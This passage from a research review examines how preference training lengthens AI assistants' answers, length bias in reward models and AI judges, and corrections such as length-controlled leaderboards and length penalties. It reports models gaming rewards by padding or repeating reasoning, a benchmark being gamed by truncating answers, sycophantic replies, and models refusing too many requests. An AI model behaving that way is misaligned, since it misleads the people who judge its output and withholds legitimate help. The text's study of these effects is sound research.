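length factor = 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

Both benchmarks in the table use a language model as the judge. The AlpacaEval score adjusts for length, but Li and colleagues calculated the Arena-Hard score without such an adjustment.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard tokens | Arena-Hard score | AlpacaEval tokens | AlpacaEval score |
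|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 1,171 | 77.2 | 778 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 2,343 | 90.6 | 1,670 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, corrected training | 1,178 | 92.8 | 765 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 1,139 | 66.6 | 737 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 2,374 | 85.8 | 1,993 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, corrected training | 1,377 | 85.9 | 859 | 44.1 |

Ordinary training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard. Corrected training raised the score slightly more than ordinary training did and barely changed the length. So the model didn't need longer answers to score higher with the judge. But the two methods produced different answers, so the results don't show that half of each long answer could be deleted without losing anything.

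For the smaller model, ordinary training raised the Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score by 6, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have seen only the improvement.

The correction was small. In the chat experiments α was 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length lost only about 0.13 per cent of its reward compared with one of average length. If that was enough to stop the growth, the long answers' advantage in reward may often have been tiny too. The algorithm divides differences in reward by the spread of rewards within each group of eight answers, so when all eight score nearly the same, a tiny advantage can have a large effect on training. A length bias could therefore double the length of answers even if it were too small to notice in individual scores.

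The same reward model gives lower scores to long maths solutions but lengthens chat answers, perhaps because it treats different kinds of question differently. On a broader benchmark that included chat, Fein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between answer length and this model's reward. That correlation is only weak evidence because it also reflects differences between questions, but it shows that a test on maths problems may not predict what happens in conversation.

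### Other reasons for long answers

Some answers get longer because they add useful detail, such as a step that a beginner may need, and raters are right to prefer them. But this can't explain all of the growth in length. Reward models gave higher scores to long rewrites that people liked less, and Qwen3-8B scored at least as well without the extra length.

Demonstrations also affect length, because a model trained on long examples will write long answers. In the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, average answers before any preference training ranged from 59 tokens in the conversations to 203 on the technical questions. Demonstrations can't explain the change in length after preference training, because the experiments compare each model with itself before and after that training. But they may explain much of the length that was already there. Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,171 tokens,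 or very roughly 900 words, before Li and colleagues began. Its developer had already trained it in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which of them made its answers that long.

Uncertainty is another possible cause. One 2024 study found that models were less certain when they gave longer answers. A model that is uncertain which answer is right might mention several, or give general background instead. Reward models could encourage this indirectly, because they penalise stated uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Training on such scores should remove that phrase, but these studies didn't test whether models then write longer answers instead of stating their uncertainty. Uncertainty alone also doesn't explain why a model gives longer answers to the same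 questions after training, unless training has made it less certain.

Some reinforcement-learning formulas can favour long answers even if the reward doesn't. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) summarises two analyses of this. Suppose a bad answer gets a reward of −1, and the algorithm spreads that penalty evenly over its tokens. Each token in a 100-token answer gets −0.01, but each token in a 400-token answer gets only −0.0025, so training discourages long failures less than short ones. A reward of +1 is also larger per token in a short answer, so training favours short successes. The net effect on length should depend on how often the model fails.

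This problem probably didn't cause the doubling in Qwen3-8B's answers. The formula that Li and colleagues print doesn't divide by the length of each answer, and their corrected training used the same algorithm. An experiment by Singhal and colleagues also suggests that the preferences lengthen answers. They balanced the technical data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. Training with the same algorithm then shortened the average answer from 203 tokens to 148. In the conversations, however, the average still rose from 59 tokens to 82 with balancing, compared with 94 without it. Rewards also still correlated strongly with length, so an even split between long and short winners doesn't guarantee an unbiased reward model.

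### Reasoning that users don't read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users often see only a summary of it or nothing, so unnecessary reasoning wastes time and money but can't confuse a reader who never sees it. The Qwen3 chat results come from models with reasoning mode switched off, so they measure text that a user would read.

Hidden reasoning can also grow longer even without a human preference for length. Developers often train it on problems with checkable answers, such as maths, and reward the model for being right. The model can then learn that another round of checking slightly improves its chances. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes models that repeat thoughts or correct themselves needlessly, which looks like careful thinking and keeps their scores high.

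Training doesn't always make reasoning longer either. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths. On a fairly easy test, ordinary training lengthened its output from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 92.1 per cent. On a harder test, its output shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 52.4 to 57.1 per cent. A report that a new model uses more tokens is therefore weak evidence that its answers are longer to read.

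### From longer answers to less understanding

The claim that preference training harms understanding holds only if training makes answers longer, the extra length contains extraneous detail, and that detail leaves readers understanding less.

Researchers have directly measured only the link between training and length. The link holds for several algorithms and datasets, although the models tested were far smaller than those behind the leading assistants. The corrected method also worked, which shows that developers can avoid the growth in length, so we can't predict from these results how long a particular company's answers will be.

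None of these researchers counted extraneous sentences before and after training, and word counts don't separate those sentences from useful elaboration. The raters' preference for shorter rewrites suggests that much of the added text was unwelcome, but they may still have fully understood the longer answers. The Qwen3 results suggest that much of the added text was unnecessary, and the survey by Wang and colleagues also describes models that pad answers with repeated statements and empty phrases.

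Researchers could measure this link by comparing one model's answers to the same questions before and after preference training. Annotators would judge the answers for a particular reader and goal, such as a child who wants to know why salt melts ice. They would mark each sentence as necessary, useful elaboration, redundant or extraneous, without knowing which version of the model wrote it. If training mostly added examples and missing steps, the longer answers might be better for that child.

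None of these experiments gave readers a comprehension or transfer test, so they also don't show whether the added length harms understanding. Experiments on learning from text show that extraneous detail can do harm, but how much depends on the detail and the reader. Interesting anecdotes hurt recall in several lessons, while more than 450 words of dull detail about plate tectonics did no measurable harm. Nobody has shown whether the text that preference training adds is more like the anecdotes or the dull detail.

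Training on preferences could harm understanding even without making answers longer. Reward models scored broad answers higher than focused ones of similar length, so training could lead an assistant to replace part of an explanation with background. A reader could then lose a step she needed, and a developer who tracked only length wouldn't notice.

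## Correcting for length in training, on leaderboards and in products

Leaderboard operators can estimate how a model would have scored if its answers had been as long as its rival's. Developers can deduct reward for extra words during training, or tell a trained assistant to be brief. These corrections reduce length, or the credit that models get for it, but some have also made models less accurate.

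### Comparing answers as if they were equally long

AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks in the Qwen3 experiments, has 805 instructions like those people give a chatbot. For each instruction, a language model compares the tested model's answer with the answer from a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the chance that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these estimates is the tested model's win rate.

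In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report that the baseline model scores 50 per cent against itself. Just telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its score to 64.3 per cent, while telling it to be concise lowered the score to 22.9 per cent.

To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's choices:

P(model's answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + φ × L + d))

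Here m is how much better the model is than the baseline, and d allows for some instructions suiting one of them more than the other. L is the difference in length, squeezed between −1 and 1 so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. φ (phi) is how strongly the judge's choices follow length. After estimating these numbers, Dubois and colleagues set L to zero and recalculate the win rate.

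Suppose that m is −0.2, φ is 0.8 and d is zero, and that the model's answer is longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation of the usual differences. L is then about 0.76:

P(win as written) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76)) ≈ 0.60

P(win at equal length) = 1 / (1 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.45

The model looks better than the baseline, but the formula attributes its lead to length.

The table shows real win rates, in per cent, for models that Dubois and colleagues told to be concise or detailed, or gave neither instruction.

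| Model | Concise: ordinary | Concise: corrected | Left alone: ordinary | Left alone: corrected | Detailed: ordinary | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

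The correction removes most of the benefit of asking GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral for detail. It removes less for Claude 2.1, whose detailed answers still beat its concise ones by 12 points, down from 15. Either the correction missed some of the judge's bias, or Claude's detailed answers really were better.

After the correction, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while a version of Mistral with answers about 28 per cent longer than the baseline's fell eight. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not correct for length at the time, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge favoured long answers more than people did.

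Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The length correction then attributed the cut answers' poor quality to their shortness, which raised the win rate from an uncorrected 3.7 per cent to 25.9 per cent. A safeguard that limits how much can be attributed to length lowered it only to 12.2 per cent.

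A similar problem can arise even when nobody is trying to game the formula. If a model never gives short answers, its score for short answers has to be extrapolated. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers to get the missing data.

The formula also doesn't account for why a longer answer won. If a model's long answers win because they include examples like the molecule count, the correction may remove credit for those examples as well as for padding.

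### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, August 2024) introduced *style control*, which adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking. Style control measures the difference in length between two answers as a share of their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

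Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival should win about 56 per cent of votes.

| Model | Rank before | Correcting for length only | For formatting only | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
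| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Correcting for formatting changed the ranks of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus more than correcting for length did, even though the formatting coefficients were small. Long answers tend to have more lists and headings, so the two corrections overlap.

LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational. Someone who asks a reasoning question may prefer an answer that works through the steps because it is better, but such an answer is also longer, so style control can wrongly count some of its quality as an effect of style. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length.

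The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. When LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added corrections for emotional tone and emoji to style control, the coefficient for length was still 0.238, eight times that for headings. In August 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made uncorrected scores the default for search because style affected votes differently there. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the site added corrections for two other biases, including one in favour of the answer on the left.

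Other leaderboards make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long each answer took to load.

### Taking length out of the reward

A corrected leaderboard gives developers less reason to train for long answers, but it doesn't change the answers themselves. For that, developers can subtract a *length penalty* from the reward during training:

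new reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

A larger λ (lambda) increases the penalty for each token. The rescaled reward that kept Qwen3-8B's answers at their original length was a milder version of the same idea.

Other researchers try to fix the reward model. Dubois and colleagues describe two systems, from 2023 and 2024, that make a reward model predict an answer's length as well as its quality. Training reduces the correlation between the two predictions, so that the quality score depends less on length.

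Developers can also correct a reward model after training it. One method draws a smooth curve through a plot of reward against length, then subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. Another, by Fein and colleagues, finds the pattern of activity inside the reward model that distinguishes long answers from short ones and removes it.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on five reward models, which had to pick the best of several answers to each question. Across all AlpacaEval questions combined, the curve method appeared to work, cutting the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

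But a reward model compares answers to the *same* question. Suppose requests for essays get long answers with high rewards, and factual questions get short answers with low rewards. Subtracting the overall trend removes that pattern, but it can leave the reward model with a bias towards the longer or the shorter of two essays. After the correction, all four of the newer reward models tended to score shorter answers to the same AlpacaEval question higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias, whichever direction that had taken. On school maths problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher.

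The curve method made the chosen AlpacaEval answers worse with two of the five reward models and better with two others. Fein and colleagues' method improved the answers with four of the five. Lamparth and Fein helped develop that method, so an independent test would be useful.

### When one bias replaces another

Even a penalty that controls length can make answers worse in another way. Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when a correction stops training from exploiting one weakness in the reward model, but training exploits another instead.

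They trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, with the same algorithm and reward model that had doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. They ran the training four times at each of three length penalties (λ = 0, 4 and 8). Afterwards, the model answered 1,000 trivia questions in its own words and rated how likely each answer was to be right. It also took a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

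| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Trivia answers correct | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Multiple-choice answers correct | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

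With the strongest penalty, the model gave shorter answers but got more trivia questions wrong while expressing slightly more confidence. Training without a penalty caused neither problem. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have missed both problems.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed expressions of doubt. At λ = 8, a 20-token caveat lowers the reward by 1.6 points, so training favors keeping it only if it raises the reward model's score by more than that. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower even without the penalty. A 20-token restatement lowers the reward by the same amount, because the penalty applies equally to useful caveats and padding.

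This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and four from greater confidence. Leaving out "I'm not sure" shouldn't make a model get more facts wrong, and the experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell.

The result is also uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95 per cent interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29 to 52 per cent, and the experiment used only one model, one reward model and one set of training questions. Answers could not exceed 256 tokens during training, so they had little room to grow even without a penalty. The milder penalty kept them close to their original length, and its effect on accuracy could be due to chance. The clear harm came from shortening answers to 11 per cent below their original length, which is different from preventing them from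 doubling.

Penalising length may have other side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which models trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, apparently because they refused too many requests. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt, so rewarding brevity could encourage flattery. But in the training experiment, the penalty didn't significantly change how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected.

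Developers often check a correction by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't show whether the correction worked, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with identical test results, but training improves the answers in one case and makes them worse in another because the models start out with different tendencies. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select answers, and then examine the resulting answers.

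Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve reported better answers after training or selection, but did not check a full set of other biases. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). *From Lists to Emojis* suggests measuring formatting too, since models of people's preferences also favour lists, bold text, links and emojis.

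### Asking a finished assistant to be brief

Shortening an assistant's answers doesn't require any training. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave software developers a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels. The 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, called for thorough answers without redundant text. What counts as redundant depends on what the reader already knows, but a fixed verbosity setting is the same for a child and an engineer.

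Dora (2025) notes in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that many companies that build products on these models ask for short answers because short answers cost less and arrive sooner. Dora, who works for Giskard, a company that tests AI models, warns that asking for short answers can make them less accurate.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) turned stories from satirical websites and similar sources into serious-sounding questions for 17 models. One question was which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the election. No country had such a plan, but one model described a secret agreement with Italy. About half the time, the models were also told to answer briefly, concisely or in a few words.

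Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were significantly worse at resisting the false stories when they had to be brief. The largest drop was about 20 per cent. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among the six with no significant change.

Dora's explanation is that a model needs space to point out a false assumption, explain the error and give the correct information. That can't be the whole reason, because "No country has such a plan" takes six words and would have passed the test. Perhaps a request for a short reply also suggests that the question has a simple answer, so the model supplies one.

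### When shorter answers were more accurate

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that asking for brevity made large models much more accurate. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems in maths, science, reading and common sense, and small models did better than large ones on 115 of them. Hakim then tested four larger models and three small ones on those 115 problems with different instructions. The instructions for brevity asked for under 50 words on maths problems, at most ten words on reading questions, and a letter with one sentence of explanation on multiple-choice questions.

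| Instruction | Large models correct | Small models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 84.4% |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% |

Hakim concludes that large models write too much and make mistakes as a result. Both groups did worse with the answer alone than with a brief explanation, so some explanation seems to help.

The 26-point gain probably exaggerates the benefit. Hakim chose these problems because large models had done badly on them, so scores were likely to rise on a second attempt whatever the new prompt said. A fairer test would use all 1,485 problems, or compare the instruction to be brief with another wording change that doesn't mention length.

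The brief instruction may also have made answers easier to mark. The marking program counted a multiple-choice answer as wrong if it couldn't find a letter, and the brief prompt asked for one while the ordinary prompt didn't. Hakim checked 200 random answers and found that the program had read 98.5 per cent of them correctly, but marking errors could be more common among problems chosen because models seemed to fail them.

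The reading questions fit this explanation. Their ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the brief instruction didn't help large models catch up with small ones: the gap went from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim's own explanation is that cutting the working does harm because these questions require a model to combine several sentences. On maths, large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 ahead, but only 13 of the problems were maths.

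The two findings are compatible even if brevity does improve accuracy on Hakim's problems. Each of those problems has a correct answer, and once a model has found it, continuing can only make the reply worse. For the questions from satirical stories, the best reply often rejects the question's premise, and an instruction to be brief seems to make models less likely to do so. Someone who asks how much salt to put on a path may want just a number, but someone who asks why salt heats ice up needs to hear that it doesn't.

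The large models in Hakim's experiment did their reasoning in the answer, so limiting the answer's length also limited their reasoning. A model that reasons privately first could reason as much as it needs and still give a short answer, but neither study tested this separately.

### What a word limit can remove

A shorter answer can be correct and still leave out something the reader needs. The short answer about salt and ice at the start has 56 words. An assistant limited to 50 words could comply by dropping "but just as many break away". Every remaining statement would be true, but a child could think that salt also pulls molecules off the ice.

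The assistant could instead shorten the last sentence to "The ice therefore melts", which omits only the fact that salty water has a lower freezing point. That would be better for the child, but worse for someone who wants to know whether a salted path can freeze again. The word limit is no reason to prefer either cut.

A word limit can also remove a caveat that only a few readers need, such as the warning about salt on new concrete.

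A length penalty would reward all these cuts about equally per word removed. A length-corrected leaderboard would penalise them only if the judge noticed something was missing, and a judge who already knows why salt melts ice might mentally supply the missing explanation without noticing. These methods control the length of the text, so an assistant could do well on all of them while its readers understood less.

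## An evaluation that could detect harm to understanding

Length penalties and length-adjusted leaderboards can make answers shorter, but only a test of readers can show whether the deleted text was harming understanding. Such tests are feasible on a large scale. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* reports a Google study that randomly assigned 4,563 people to read difficult texts, versions simplified by a language model, or both. Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 44.3 per cent for readers of the originals.

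Simplifying a passage didn't always shorten it. Simplification helped most, by 38 percentage points, on a question about a lung disease, where the simplified passage was about a quarter longer than the original. The model had added short definitions, explaining for example that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs. An evaluation of extra detail therefore has to be able to detect benefits as well as harm.

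### Three versions of one answer

For the question about salt and ice, researchers could assign each reader at random to one of three versions:

- *Core*: the 56-word answer.
- *Extras*: the core answer plus the lines about salaries and calcium chloride and the restatement that begins "In other words". These add 42 words.
- *Elaboration*: the core answer plus the molecule count, which adds 44 words.

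Comparing the core answer with the answer that includes the extras shows whether the assistant's additions together do harm, but not whether the harm comes from their content or from the added length. The answers with the extras and with the elaboration are almost equally long (98 and 100 words), so a difference in understanding between them must come from what the added words convey. The core group is still needed to show whether the extras hurt understanding or the molecule count helped it.

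Comparing the core answer with the elaboration also checks the test itself. If beginners learn no more with the molecule count, either the count is less useful than it looks or the test is too crude to detect its benefit. If readers of both longer versions do worse than readers of the core answer, length itself may be the problem.

The extras should stay where the assistant put them, since anecdotes seem to do more harm at the start of a text than at the end. A real evaluation would also need perhaps 40 questions, because a result from one answer about salt might not hold for other subjects. Two editors could independently mark what to remove from each answer for a particular reader and goal. Every question should appear in all three versions, so that the effect of length isn't confused with the difficulty of the subject.

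To get closer to real use, researchers could let people pick from a list the questions they want answered, then choose at random which version of each answer they see.

### What to ask the readers

| Measure | What readers do | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Explain why salt melts ice without looking back | How many of the main ideas they recall |
| Transfer | Say whether sugar and sand would melt ice, and why | Whether they can apply the explanation to a new case |
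| Error detection | Find the mistake in "Salt melts ice by giving off heat as it dissolves" | Whether they would notice a plausible wrong explanation |
| Confidence | Give the chance that each of their answers is right | Whether they know what they have not understood |
| Reading time | Read at their own speed | What the extra words cost them |
| Delayed test | Answer new questions a week later | Whether the differences last |

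Sugar would melt ice, but sand wouldn't, because sand doesn't dissolve. A reader who has only learned that "things you sprinkle on ice melt it" would wrongly predict that sand would too.

The evaluation includes the error about heat because the line about calcium chloride could lead readers to make it. Readers should also see some correct statements. Otherwise, those who object to everything would seem to be good at finding mistakes.

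Readers shouldn't be able to see the assistant's answer during the test. In the Google experiment, taking the text away lowered accuracy by up to about nine points, although simplification helped by about the same amount whether or not readers could see the text. The evaluation also has to measure confidence separately, because confidence rose significantly in most subjects, even where accuracy hardly changed.

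Written explanations are harder to collect than multiple-choice answers. In a pilot for the Google experiment, many explanations were too short to be useful, possibly because people on survey platforms earn more by finishing quickly. Researchers could pay a bonus for complete explanations. Raters should not know which version each person read.

The immediate test could affect the delayed one, because people remember things better after practising them. Some readers should therefore take only the delayed test.

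### Answers that people prefer but learn less from

After the delayed test, each reader could compare two versions of the same answer and choose the one they would rather have received. Asking earlier would show readers text meant for another group, which could change their test scores.

Each person can read only one version first, so researchers can't tell which one would have taught a particular person more. But they can compare the groups that read each version, question by question. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the salt answer with the extras, but those who read it do worse on transfer than those who read the core answer. The salt question would then count as a case where the preferred answer teaches less.

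Even if the two versions taught equally well, readers of the preferred version would score lower on about 20 of the 40 questions because of random differences between readers. To allow for this, researchers could use half of the readers to identify the questions where the preferred version did worse, then check whether it also does worse on those questions with the other half.

### How many readers it would take

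The number of readers depends on how small an effect the experiment has to detect. For 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists) and a two-sided 5 per cent threshold for significance, the number of people per group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The 2026 and 2020 meta-analyses of seductive details found average effects of 0.16 and 0.33:

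n = 15.68 / 0.16² ≈ 610

n = 15.68 / 0.33² ≈ 145

Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. With three groups, the experiment would need about 1,840 people to detect an effect of 0.16, or about 435 to detect one of 0.33. If researchers recruited 435 people and the true effect was 0.16, they would have only about a 27 per cent chance of detecting it.

A finding of no difference would also be more informative in a larger experiment. With 610 people per group and equal average scores, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.11, which excludes a harm of 0.16. With 145 per group, it would run from about −0.23 to 0.23, so a harm of 0.16 would still be quite possible.

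These numbers are for one comparison on one measure. Three comparisons on each of six measures give 18 chances of a false positive, so on average about one would look significant even if the versions were equally good. Researchers should therefore choose the main comparison in advance, such as the transfer scores of the core group against those of the group with the extras. They should also recruit more people to allow for those who don't return for the delayed test. If a quarter don't return, each group has to start with about 820.

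Each reader could see several answers, with a different version for each question. This would take fewer people because we could compare each reader's scores across versions. But after a test or two, readers may start studying the answers instead of reading them as they normally would.

### Beginners, experts and follow-up questions

An average could hide opposite effects on beginners and experts, so researchers should first measure what people already know. General chemistry questions asked a day earlier would be better than questions about salt and ice, which would show readers what to look for.

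If half of the readers are beginners, detecting a difference between the effects on beginners and experts takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If the extras harmed beginners by 0.33 and didn't affect experts, each version would need about 580 readers to detect the difference. An experiment planned for an average effect of 0.16 would have just about enough. The Google experiment couldn't test for such a difference because it excluded people with a background in the subject of the text.

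Chatbot users can also ask about anything they didn't understand. To allow for this, a random half of each group could question the assistant before the test, and it would reply in the same style as its first answer. If the extra detail harms understanding only when people can't ask questions, then asking makes up for the harm, though the extra time should count as a drawback. If the harm remains even when people can ask, they may not realise that they have something to ask about.

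### Three existing evaluations

Existing evaluations cover parts of this design. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) contains 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. GPT-4 wrote explanations for people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education, and people acting as teachers judged which level each explanation suited.

Their judgement matched the intended level for only about half of GPT-4's explanations, while guessing would have matched a third. It matched for 79 per cent of the explanations that the researchers had picked from websites, but that figure comes from 40 questions, compared with 400 for GPT-4.

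In a second study, an explanation counted as informative only if learners said it introduced a concept that was new to them and connected with something they already knew. The explanations from websites were about 20 per cent more informative than GPT-4's. Results were worst for physics graduates, who got a GPT-4 explanation that was both meant for graduates and informative to them on only 19 per cent of questions.

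This is useful evidence that one explanation doesn't suit everyone, although the 2023 version of GPT-4 is now very old. But Joshi and colleagues did not test what anyone had understood. The line about salaries is new to most people and connects with a word they know, so it could pass both their questions and count as informative even if it made the reader forget why the ice melts.

In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) studied a chatbot with a slider that let readers choose among five levels of complexity for its answers. Sixteen people, mostly academics, used it to explore unfamiliar scientific topics. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten said the levels needed to be more distinct.

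The researchers then asked five models to write five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers from college students to senior researchers. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones, and information as the number of separate facts. The best model increased jargon at every step for 46 per cent of the questions, and information for 33 per cent. Five versions in random order would show an increase at every step less than 1 per cent of the time, so the models did far better than chance, but users couldn't rely on the slider. Length was easier to control, and one model increased it at every step for 99 per cent of the questions.

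A slider could help an engineer who knows she wants less explanation, but it can't help a reader who doesn't know which step she has missed. Panigrahi and August also count more facts at a higher level as a success, whatever the facts are. A model could score higher on this measure by adding the line about salaries to the version for senior researchers.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, come closest to measuring extraneous detail. Their benchmark has 1,024 questions based on physics, biology and history textbooks, each of which asks for a particular kind of explanation. A user might ask why Rome fell, for example, and want only the economic causes. A language model checks which of the known explanations appear in the answer, and calculates two scores:

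- *Recall* is the share of the requested explanations that the answer includes.
- *Precision* is the share of the explanations in the answer that the user requested.

An answer that included every known explanation would have a precision of about 41 per cent. GPT-5 scored 40 per cent, so it was no more selective. When it also received documents containing the facts it needed, its answers became half as long, but its precision rose only to 49 per cent. It had mostly shortened the unrequested explanations instead of omitting them. An explicit instruction to omit them raised GPT-5's precision to 52 per cent but slightly lowered the precision of the three other models tested.

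This is good evidence that making an answer shorter doesn't necessarily make it more focused. But the benchmark detects only alternative explanations. It could penalise an answer for suggesting that heat from dissolving salt melts the ice, but not for including the line about salaries, which doesn't explain melting. Kim and Kim also acknowledge that they did not measure how much unrequested explanations hinder readers. Someone who wanted the economic causes of Rome's fall might find a sentence about the army easy to skip.

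### Can simulated readers replace people?

Recruiting 1,840 people for every new model would be slow and expensive. One alternative is a *simulated reader*, a language model that reads an answer and then takes the test as a person might. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) found that simulated beginners did better with worked examples than with practice problems, while simulated experts did equally well with both. This resembles the expertise reversal effect in people. But the model's training data probably described that effect, so the result doesn't show that the model could predict something researchers don't already know.

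Language models have too much prior knowledge to simulate readers easily. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) compared simulated readers with 30 students who answered questions before and after reading about scientific findings. The table shows how the simulated readers' answers changed as the researchers added features one at a time.

| Reader | Correct | Incorrect | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
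| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answers directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| It also plays different kinds of student | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| It also answers from a short memory of the text | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| It can also say "I do not know" | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| It also draws its answer from stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Telling the model to act like a student made almost no difference. The other changes brought its average close to the students' average, but it still couldn't predict well which texts taught students more. The correlation between simulated and real learning was only about 0.26. An evaluation of extra detail needs that kind of prediction because it compares two versions of the same answer.

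Other tests have found similar problems. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested 11 models on 489 questions from a US national assessment. Strong models outperformed the average student in every grade. Asking the models to answer like an average student changed their scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched real students across subjects and grades.

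Simulated users may also be a poor substitute for people in the part of the experiment with follow-up questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of them with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated ones were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. That range is more than twice the gain from simplifying texts in the Google experiment, though the tasks were very different.

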